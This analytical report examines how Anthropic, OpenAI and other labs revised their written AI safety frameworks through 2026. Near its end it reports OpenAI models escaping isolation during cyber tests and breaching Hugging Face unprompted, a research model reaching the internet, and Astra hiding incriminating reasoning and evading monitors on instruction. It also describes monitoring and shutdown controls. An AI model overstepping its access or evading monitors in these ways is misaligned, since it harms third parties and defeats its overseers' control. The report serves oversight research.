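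Accounts tend to describe changes by theme, so splitting one commitment into three can raise the rate without any change in the documents. Zhu therefore repeated the calculation for whole sections, counting a section as announced if the account identified at least one change in it. The strict rate fell to 49%, meaning that about half of the changed sections still contained no change that the account fully identified. The lenient rate fell to 20%.

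A long explanation did not help readers much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long and fully identified 28 of 86 changes. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 was 358 words long and identified 14 of 27. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to omit less, although eight pairs are too few to measure this well. A redline shows every edit, but not which edits matter or whether they strengthen or weaken the framework.

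Companies do not account for every change. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 without changing the version number, and Zhu found two material changes in the new file, one of which narrowed the range of models the framework covers. Companies also moved commitments to other documents, and in six of the eight moves for which an account existed, the account did not connect the commitment to its new location. Anthropic moved its security-audit commitments into a separate compliance framework in this way. It has since withdrawn three earlier versions of that compliance framework, so readers can see the company's list of changes but cannot check it against the old texts.

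Developers were more open about strengthening commitments than about loosening them. On the strict measure, their accounts failed to give the direction of the change for 70% of loosened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. On the lenient measure, which counts only changes whose subject the account left out entirely, the figures were 33% and 30%. Accounts were therefore more likely to name the subject without giving the direction when a commitment had been loosened.

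The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for the direction of change. Zhu reports that a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but the test treats every change as independent, and changes in the same revision are not. A safer test compares whole revisions. Loosening changes were silent more often than strengthening ones in seven of the eight, which would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time if direction made no difference. However, some of these comparisons are weak. OpenAI strengthened only two commitments, and the gap in Anthropic's version 3.0 was 2 percentage points. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, since the people who write change logs may simply be more enthusiastic about the new measures they have designed.

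The strict rate rose from 60% in the three revisions before California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 to 67% in the five after it, so by this measure the law did not bring clearer accounts. Over all twelve pairs, the share of changes that loosened a commitment fell slightly, from 78% to 72%.

The figures are too few and too mixed to show the law's effect. The groups contain different companies, and the two with accounts from both before and after the law took effect moved in opposite directions: Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Developers also knew the effective date in advance, and xAI published one of its "before" versions two days ahead of it, on 30 December 2025. Because the law requires a justification and not a list of changes, a company could comply fully and remain just as silent by Zhu's measure.

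### How much the 75% can show

The headline figure covers only commitments that already existed, but developers also added 173 new ones. If every addition counts as tightening, loosening makes up 230 of 479 changes, or 48%, and the two look roughly balanced.

That recalculation depends heavily on Meta, which added 57 commitments in a single revision. Without Meta, the share is 55%. The recalculation also favors the developers, because Zhu counts a promise of any strength as a commitment. A new sentence saying that a company "may" consult outside experts would count as much as a new duty to consult them. The count of Naver's additions is probably too high as well, since the study compared its new framework with a short English summary of the old one.

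The rule for mixed changes, by contrast, raises the share of changes coded as weakened. Zhu flagged 54 changes as both strengthening and weakening a commitment, and coded them as weakened. Leaving them out lowers the headline share to 70%, and counting them as strengthened would lower it to about 58%. If every addition also counted as strengthened, the share would be about 37%. Reasonable people could therefore use the same coding to report either that most changes weakened commitments or that most strengthened them.

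A deeper problem is that a count gives every change the same weight. There were 249 upward changes, including additions, and 230 downward ones. The frameworks became stricter overall only if the average upward change mattered more than about 92% as much as the average downward one, and nobody has measured whether it did.

Anthropic's version 3.0 shows why a comparison of versions should weigh changes as well as count them. When the company dropped its promise to pause, it began to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. GovAI values the reports, but expects that one admitting to unacceptable risk would not provoke the reaction that a pause would. A stopping rule can prevent a dangerous release, while a reporting duty lets outsiders know about it and perhaps object. Probably few people would consider the two commitments equal, but a simple count of those added and removed comes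 close to treating them that way.

Language models did most of the coding. A Claude model made the first pass, then Zhu decided 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the other 466 based on a spot check. Three repeat runs closely matched one another on which changes were material, but at least one run differed from the existing codes in 249 rows, and Zhu reviewed all of these again. No other person coded the documents. The models all used Zhu's codebook, so they could all repeat any mistake in it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies under study.

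The finding on the direction of change held up well under these checks. The share of loosened commitments was 77% before the re-examination and 75% after it. On a sample of 50 commitments, the share was 78% and 77% when coded by two other Claude models, compared with 85% in Zhu's coding. The lenient silent rate was much less stable. It fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu reclassified silent changes as partially announced. The coders found it hard to agree on what separates a vague mention from a full announcement, so the silent revision rates are less reliable than the finding on direction.

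Even perfect coding of the changes would describe only the documents. According to GovAI, Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place when it issued version 3.0 of its framework, but it did loosen 56 written commitments. Those edits mostly changed what the company might do later.

The coding also does not separate the common minimum from promises that went beyond it. To measure whether that minimum weakened, someone would have to sort the 230 loosened commitments by whether the Seoul agreement, or most other developers, also required them.

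### Learning or retreat

Developers can reply that they always meant to revise these documents. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced its first framework, it expected the text to "evolve significantly as we learn from its implementation". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that very specific promises may not suit future systems that people understand poorly and whose safeguards are changing fast. A precise rule written too early can direct effort to the wrong test, and loosening it may then make the company safer.

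A strict rule can also distort the judgement that triggers it. According to GovAI, Anthropic argues that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have required very expensive safeguards or a pause. If so, a weaker promise might produce a more honest assessment.

Learning alone, however, does not explain why so many changes went the same way. Experience should show that some early promises were too strict and others too lax. If learning were the only reason companies loosened three commitments for every one they tightened, the early versions must have been too strict far more often than too lax. That is plausible, since companies wrote them when the promises required little of them, but it is very close to the critics' view that companies gave up promises once keeping them became burdensome. Reviewers for the Future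 of Life Institute called the retreat from pause pledges a "moving goalpost".

A company that is learning would drop easy promises that turned out to be useless and keep demanding ones that work, while a company in retreat would drop the demanding ones whether they work or not. Researchers could test which explanation fits Zhu's published data by having people rate how demanding each commitment is without seeing what later happened to it.

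A comparison could also cover what replaced the old text. If a company learns that a threshold measures the wrong thing, it should often be able to write a better one. Zhu finds instead that qualitative descriptions repeatedly replace numbers in thresholds. This is some evidence against learning as the explanation for the changes, although a company may discover that a number was meaningless before it knows what should replace it.

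The timing of a revision can also suggest why it was made. A revision looks like learning if it follows published test results and changes the rule they discredited, and like retreat if it removes a safeguard shortly before the release of a model that would have needed it. Stelling and colleagues consider changes near important deployment decisions especially hard to interpret when the company gives no reasons. They credit Anthropic with explaining version 3.0 at length, which at least lets outsiders dispute the reasoning. But a good explanation doesn't prove that a company has learned, because a company under commercial pressure can also give one.

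The best evidence would come from inside the companies. For example, Google DeepMind could publish how often its monitoring found a new problem before and after September 2025, and how often it then updated the safety case. If it still updates the safety case whenever a serious problem appears, changing "will" to "may" in its promise probably removed some routine paperwork. If monitoring kept finding problems but updates became rare, the company used the discretion it gave itself to skip them.

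## Anthropic's scaling policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic issued nine versions of its scaling policy between September 2023 and July 2026 and published a good deal about its safety work over the same period, so we can check whether a developer's effort follows its written standard. Anthropic now promises less about its most dangerous future models than it did in 2023, but it discloses more about its current ones and has sometimes done more than its policy required.

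### What the first policy was for

Anthropic wanted its first policy to start a race to the top and also to put pressure on Anthropic itself. If a model could not launch without certain safeguards, a fast-growing staff would have to treat building them as part of the launch. The company also planned to use its thresholds to persuade governments and rivals, by showing them its evidence whenever a model reached one. It expected from the start that one company might be unable to build some later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by states. It hoped that by the time these were needed, governments would see the danger and help.

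In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the internal pressure had worked, because the need to comply with ASL-3 led it to build increasingly accurate classifiers at a reasonable cost. It also considered the race to the top a partial success. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, some companies built similar classifiers against biological weapons, and California, New York and the EU began to require published frameworks. The timing is consistent with Anthropic's having influenced these changes, but Anthropic is judging its own influence, and METR and the governments behind the Seoul commitments wanted the same kind of policy.

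Anthropic mostly failed to persuade others. It had expected a model to cross a threshold clearly enough to alarm people, but its test results were ambiguous and made a weak case. Governments also moved slowly, and American policy shifted towards competitiveness. The highest safety levels depended on outside help that Anthropic did not get.

### Versions 1.0 to 2.2

Version 2.0, released in October 2024, required less frequent testing. Anthropic had promised a full round of tests whenever a model's effective compute (a combined measure of computing power and efficiency) grew fourfold, or after three months of improvements made after training. It extended the three months to six. Anthropic admitted at the time that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and said the delay had improved them. The extension lowered the standard by far more than a three-day delay required, though more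 thorough tests may well be worth a longer wait.

Anthropic admitted other lapses. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish a promised safety margin, which required a model to be clearly safe even if its effective compute grew sixfold. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It began tracking the gaps in its techniques, but it replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates, lowering that written standard to match its practice.

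Other changes in version 2.0 lowered the standard in some places and raised it in others, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic lowered the standard for models able to copy themselves and survive without human help, which would now trigger only further tests and faster preparation instead of stronger safeguards. It raised the standard by adding a threshold for models that significantly speed up AI research, and by requiring itself to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold instead of relying on tests specified in advance. It also replaced its detailed lists of safeguards with descriptions of the result they should achieve, which did not clearly raise or lower the standard.

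In March 2025, version 2.1 of the policy added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the AI research threshold in two, one for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher and one for models that could dramatically accelerate progress. These changes raised the standard, but Anthropic also weakened it by dropping a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

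Version 2.2 changed a single footnote on 14 May 2025. The ASL-3 security standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic therefore no longer had to be able to stop a skilled engineer from stealing a model's weights for money, or a less skilled employee from stealing them for a foreign government.

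The company activated ASL-3 that same month, so it narrowed the standard just as the standard took effect. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards) than from theft. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could equally have made it in October 2024, when it rewrote the ASL-3 security rules. The timing suggests that the approaching obligation contributed to the change.

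### Version 3.0 and the end of the unilateral promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* and *Version 2.2* (both 2025) open with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

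Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
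| A model helps expert teams make new types of weapon | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the threat | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with RAND Security Level 4 |
| A widely trusted model could carry out sabotage | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that the model will not do so |
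| AI automates or dramatically accelerates research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test alignment and improve attacks on its own safeguards | Probably reach Level 4, guard against every insider and show that models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |

RAND's levels describe how well a company protects its model weights. Level 5, which RAND considers impossible at present, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the institutions most capable of cyberattacks. Anthropic recommends Level 4 but does not promise to reach it. Its recommendation for automated research also calls for protection against malicious employees with the highest access, up to the chief executive. Nine months earlier, the company had excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 standard.

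Anthropic kept its existing safeguards for the first danger in the table and also expects to meet the industry recommendation. It lowered its standard for the more advanced dangers, where the old policy had required adequate safeguards or a pause. The company had considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

The remaining promises to delay are in the appendix on competitors. Anthropic will delay if it has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no rival will soon do the same. This obligation ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong argument for the model's safety, Anthropic will also delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. If just one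 rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

These promises do not cover what is probably the most likely case, in which several developers are similarly advanced and at least one is careless. Anthropic does not have to match careful rivals if any rival is careless, and its obligation as the leader ends if a rival keeps up, even a careful one. Anthropic itself decides whether these conditions hold, and expects to often lack the information to be sure. The promise to copy better safeguards is closer to a ratchet, since a rival's improvement obliges Anthropic to try to match it, but it applies only to improvements that are no more expensive for Anthropic than for the rival.

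In return, Anthropic took on new disclosure duties. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report on its deployed models and explain why their benefits justify their risks. If it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and grade its own progress. The goals are not binding, but it promises to try not to weaken them just because it is failing to reach them.

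Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their criticisms, apart from confidential information. These rules raised the standard of disclosure.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The change divided people who had followed the policy closely. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was among those who said the company had broken a promise.

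One defence of the change is that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, as GovAI observes. Keeping the old promise might also have done harm by handing the lead to less careful developers. And if the company was never going to keep it, outsiders were relying on protection that did not exist. GovAI would rather a company be honest about such constraints than make promises it will not keep, though it worries that rivals will use the change as an excuse. Anthropic had also always called the policy a living document and published each revision.

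Critics give more weight to how people relied on the promise. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people relied on it when making important decisions. Suppose an engineer joined Anthropic in 2024 because it had promised to stop if it could not make a model safe. That engineer would take little comfort in the current classifiers being as good as before, since the promise was about future models. Anthropic also knew in 2023 that later safeguards might be too difficult for one company, so it can't easily present that difficulty as a discovery.

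There is no sign that Anthropic trained or released a model in breach of the promise before withdrawing it. But a promise to stop matters mainly when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected that to become the case. The critics are therefore right that the promise gave much less assurance than its wording suggested, though the defenders are right that withdrawing it did not immediately make the public less protected.

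### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. It spent much of this effort deciding what counts as AI dramatically accelerating AI research. In version 3.0, the trigger was a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive.

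Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1*, published on 2 April 2026, uses the first meaning. For example, if computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined gain is a factor of 9, and doubling the pace would raise it to 81. This is a much higher bar than doubling productivity, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that researchers would have to work about four to nine times as fast to double overall progress, and perhaps ten times as fast to sustain it as new ideas become harder to find.

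Other edits in version 3.1 made the threshold easier to reach. Models would now also meet it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and the company could act on an acceleration that it expected but had not yet observed. Version 3.1 therefore tightened the standard in some ways and loosened it in others. Anthropic also wrote that it remained free to pause in cases that the appendix on competitors does not cover, and would "strongly consider" doing so, but it did not commit to pausing.

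Version 3.2, on 29 April, raised the standard of oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, on 26 May, Anthropic redefined the threshold for new types of chemical and biological weapon. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could give significant help towards a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Now it must be able to substitute for scarce, world-leading experts, but the weapon need only be about as damaging as COVID-19. Because the new threshold requires more ability but less damage, it is hard to say whether a model would reach it earlier or later than the old one.

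Version 3.4, on 8 July, made the automated-research threshold harder to reach. The pace of progress must now also be double the fastest pace that Anthropic has sustained without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models. Further acceleration must seem likely, whereas before it only had to be possible. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, not cases where AI merely made up for a slowdown elsewhere.

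The same version requires Anthropic to give the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, rather than to everyone with regular clearance. The rest receive a version with minimal redactions. This weakens an internal check, because employees who have seen the full report can object if the public version hides too much. But Anthropic must now acknowledge each redaction, which it says it already did in its previous report.

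### What Anthropic did in practice

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy arguably required the ASL-3 safeguards that the company activated in 2025, although Anthropic describes the activation as a precaution, which suggests effort beyond the written standard. The policy required the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold, and it could no longer do so for biological weapons. This is good evidence that a strict written standard can produce effort, particularly since Anthropic says it developed its classifiers in order to comply.

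Anthropic did do more than its policy required in February 2026. The policy required a detailed account of the risk from misaligned goals only if a model crossed the lower of its two research thresholds. Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but found this increasingly hard to establish and thought its judgement was too subjective. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, keeping a promise it had made when it launched the previous model.

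In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. None of the thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy concerned cyberattacks, so the company had no written duty to hold the model back. The restriction is the best evidence that the policy had not become the limit of Anthropic's effort. But nobody could have predicted the restriction from the policy, which also did not determine when it should end.

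Anthropic has also met some of its Roadmap goals early. It promised to build an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty combined, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October 2026, almost three months before the target date. Anthropic had set this goal with only moderate confidence, so it probably didn't choose the goal to be easy.

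In at least one case, though, Anthropic's practice appears to have fallen below its standard without the company noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's report, describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers for known types of chemical and biological weapon. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself and revised its earlier assessment of the risk. The gap was probably a breach of its promise to keep these protections at least as strong as before, and it affected the safeguard that the company most often cites as a success. The disclosure also shows the value of the reports. Mowshowitz, who had doubted that they would be useful, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong and that the company revealed alarming facts it did not have to disclose.

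The outside reviews also went beyond what the policy required, since Anthropic did not yet have to commission any. In one, METR (2026) found that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The reviews' terms, however, were weaker than those the policy sets for a mandatory review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review of the August report or redacted any part of it, although it made no redactions.

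### The acceleration threshold in November 2026

The August report also contained the hardest judgement Anthropic had yet made under its policy. Anthropic said publicly that AI had accelerated its progress by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures.

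According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models on 15 July was low, but the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not, so the public statement was defensible as a best guess. However, it fell short of the candour Anthropic says it intends for these reports, because readers could not tell how close the call was. Anthropic had also made the threshold harder to reach a week before 15 July, and in such a close case the new wording may have affected the conclusion.

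METR's broader study found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from it that the company had already crossed the threshold. Other outsiders have little evidence to judge by. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The race models predict that transparency about capabilities has this drawback, but the redactions leave the public to trust Anthropic about whether it has crossed the most important threshold.

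On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Acting on a forecast was more cautious than waiting for measurements, which show an acceleration only after it has begun. But the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic meant or how much acceleration it expected, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website.

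The decision has few consequences under the current policy. Anthropic should carry out the plans it already listed, such as logging its critical development work and using AI to search the logs for signs of trouble. It must delay only if one of the conditions about competitors applies. It is unclear whether an outside review is now mandatory, because the policy requires one only when a report covers a model past the threshold, and Anthropic has not said that any current model has passed it.

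The old policy would probably have required much more. Version 2.1 called for safeguards beyond ASL-3 for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. If the original promise had survived, Anthropic would have needed those safeguards, which it had never fully defined, before it trained or released the models it was forecasting. The February revision therefore had a practical effect within nine months, even though it lowered no safeguard at the time.

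Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development of AI capabilities, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported those calls alongside METR's finding. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes from the company's first filing for the share sale that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company even if other developers did not, but would slow down only together with the rest of the industry.

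In a filing on 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it was considering changing the policy to keep the development of frontier models under human control, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前*, 2026). If the company adopts such a rule without making it depend on competitors, it will restore the kind of limit on its own development that it gave up in February.

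## Revisions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all loosened some of their written promises since early 2025, as Anthropic has. OpenAI's case is the most informative because it includes the company's response to a real danger. In the four months after an accident in July 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and tightened its internal rules beyond what its framework required.

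### OpenAI's framework in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI published a trial version of its framework, called Beta, in December 2023. It covered cybersecurity, persuasion, weapons of mass destruction and "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy and improve itself. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz quotes a promise that a dedicated Preparedness team would run the tests. He approves of the separate thresholds for deploying a model and for training it further.

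Version 2 followed on 15 April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. A model reaches "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development.

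OpenAI now tracks a danger closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met these criteria. Nuclear and radiological weapons, along with other forms of model autonomy, became "research categories". OpenAI promises to study these further but does not put them through the same threshold process.

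OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether. It argued that persuasion does not fit the definition of severe harm and needs society-wide solutions, and said it would rely on its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for regulation or for its ordinary product rules. The decision follows from criteria that OpenAI itself chose. A framework restricted to immediate or irreversible harms will tend to miss large-scale manipulation of voters, which could do great harm slowly.

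Some of the loosening was harder to notice. The Beta framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, while version 2 ties them mainly to deployments. OpenAI had also promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. Zhu found that all that remains is a clause leaving outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and that the company's list of changes does not mention the difference. The list also omits a new footnote under which models derived from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no further safety measures. This is sensible for a smaller copy of a safe model but riskier for a model that has had further training, although OpenAI makes an exception if it has reason to expect a significant gain in ability.

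The main addition was the Safeguards Report. OpenAI had previously reported what a model could do in a scorecard, according to its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Staff must now also list the ways a particular deployment could lead to severe harm, match each with safeguards, give evidence that those safeguards work and estimate the remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The report is close to a safety case, and requiring it raised the written standard. A critic quoted in Fortune accused OpenAI of quietly reducing its commitments but was still glad that the company had updated the framework, since it wasn't strictly required to.

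### What OpenAI's competitor clause permits

Version 2 also has a competitor clause, which lets OpenAI lower its requirements in a risk area if another company develops or releases a model at the High or Critical level in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

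A reasonable argument for such a clause is that if attackers can use an unguarded model elsewhere, strict safeguards at OpenAI would inconvenience legitimate users and prevent few attacks. The clause also avoids some of the theoretical dangers of competitor clauses. A rival has to be careless, not merely fast, to trigger it, it affects only one area of danger, and it stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the rival's level. But no outsider has to confirm the rival's conduct, and OpenAI does not have to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

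The condition about overall risk becomes easier to satisfy as other companies behave worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's unguarded model leads to 100 serious attacks a year, and that relaxing OpenAI's safeguards would add 4. OpenAI could plausibly say that 4% is not a meaningful increase. If OpenAI and five other companies all relaxed their safeguards on this reasoning, and each added 4 attacks, the total would reach 124.

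The argument for the clause also applies only to misuse. A careless release by a rival gives attackers an alternative to OpenAI's model, but it does not make OpenAI's model less likely to break out of a test. OpenAI has separate safeguards against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions), but the clause lets the company lower the safeguards in an area without distinguishing between misuse and misalignment.

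Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. None of the competitor clause's conditions apply to this step, so a rival's carelessness could lower the standard without an announcement. Rivals' models should not change which abilities OpenAI regards as dangerous, because OpenAI judges those against a fixed baseline of tools from 2021.

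### The Hugging Face breach and the Astra model

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced some safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The breach reached the company's production infrastructure, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

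OpenAI had known that something like this could happen. Version 2 warned that a model able to get past isolation and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. However, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every training and testing run in which models used tools.

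The company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for its output) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

While OpenAI was dealing with the breach, it found that Astra, a different unreleased model, might be its first to reach the Critical threshold. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

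The breach and the written threshold put pressure on OpenAI together, but the order of events helps to separate their effects. OpenAI used the two-week pause after the breach to isolate research models more strictly and to extend its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Once it suspected that Astra was Critical, OpenAI extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and reserved its strictest security for Astra and other cyber work. The breach therefore changed the rules for a broad class of models, and the threshold added stricter rules for one of them. OpenAI says the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

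OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. Committing that much computing power is better evidence of effort than adding a paragraph to a safety framework. Detectors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each token, or small piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

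### Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt

Version 2 says that when a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Some training and testing continued, but OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing work on a model specifically because of the model's hacking ability.

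OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, the company concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after first saying it could not rule out that level.

OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise, because it put the new controls in place before it formally rated the model as Critical. But it had already treated the model as possibly Critical for several weeks before that rating, and the framework also calls for additional safeguards for models that are only forecast to reach that level. An outsider who read "halt further development" in 2025 would probably have expected all work on such a model to stop until the company had set the standard, but OpenAI continued part of the work while setting it.

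The company did miss a softer target, its expectation in version 2 that it would update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It announced the rewrite on 18 August, eleven days after it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level. In late September, it was still working on a framework for its new practices. Axios noted that most of the existing framework dated from 2023.

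OpenAI still delayed valuable work for safety reasons after weakening its pledge to pause. A weaker pledge evidently does not rule out a pause, but it gives outsiders less reason to expect one.

It is harder to say whether the safeguards kept up with the model. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of forbidden requests for cyber help, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a nearly fivefold drop. If a successful request to Astra is more than five times as useful to an attacker as one to Sol, refusals alone now provide less protection than before. OpenAI also uses classifiers and restricts access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, so overall protection may still have improved.

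OpenAI also tested for a repeat of the breach by placing tempting targets around very difficult hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. Astra also sometimes succeeded in evading its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. The company was therefore monitoring far more of its work while written reasoning, one of the main things it monitored, was becoming less reliable.

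### From pauses to standing rules

The controls that OpenAI introduced in August were meant to prevent a single failure from giving a model unauthorised internet access. Yet the company again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the stricter rules that resulted. Frontier training now takes place without a live internet connection. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

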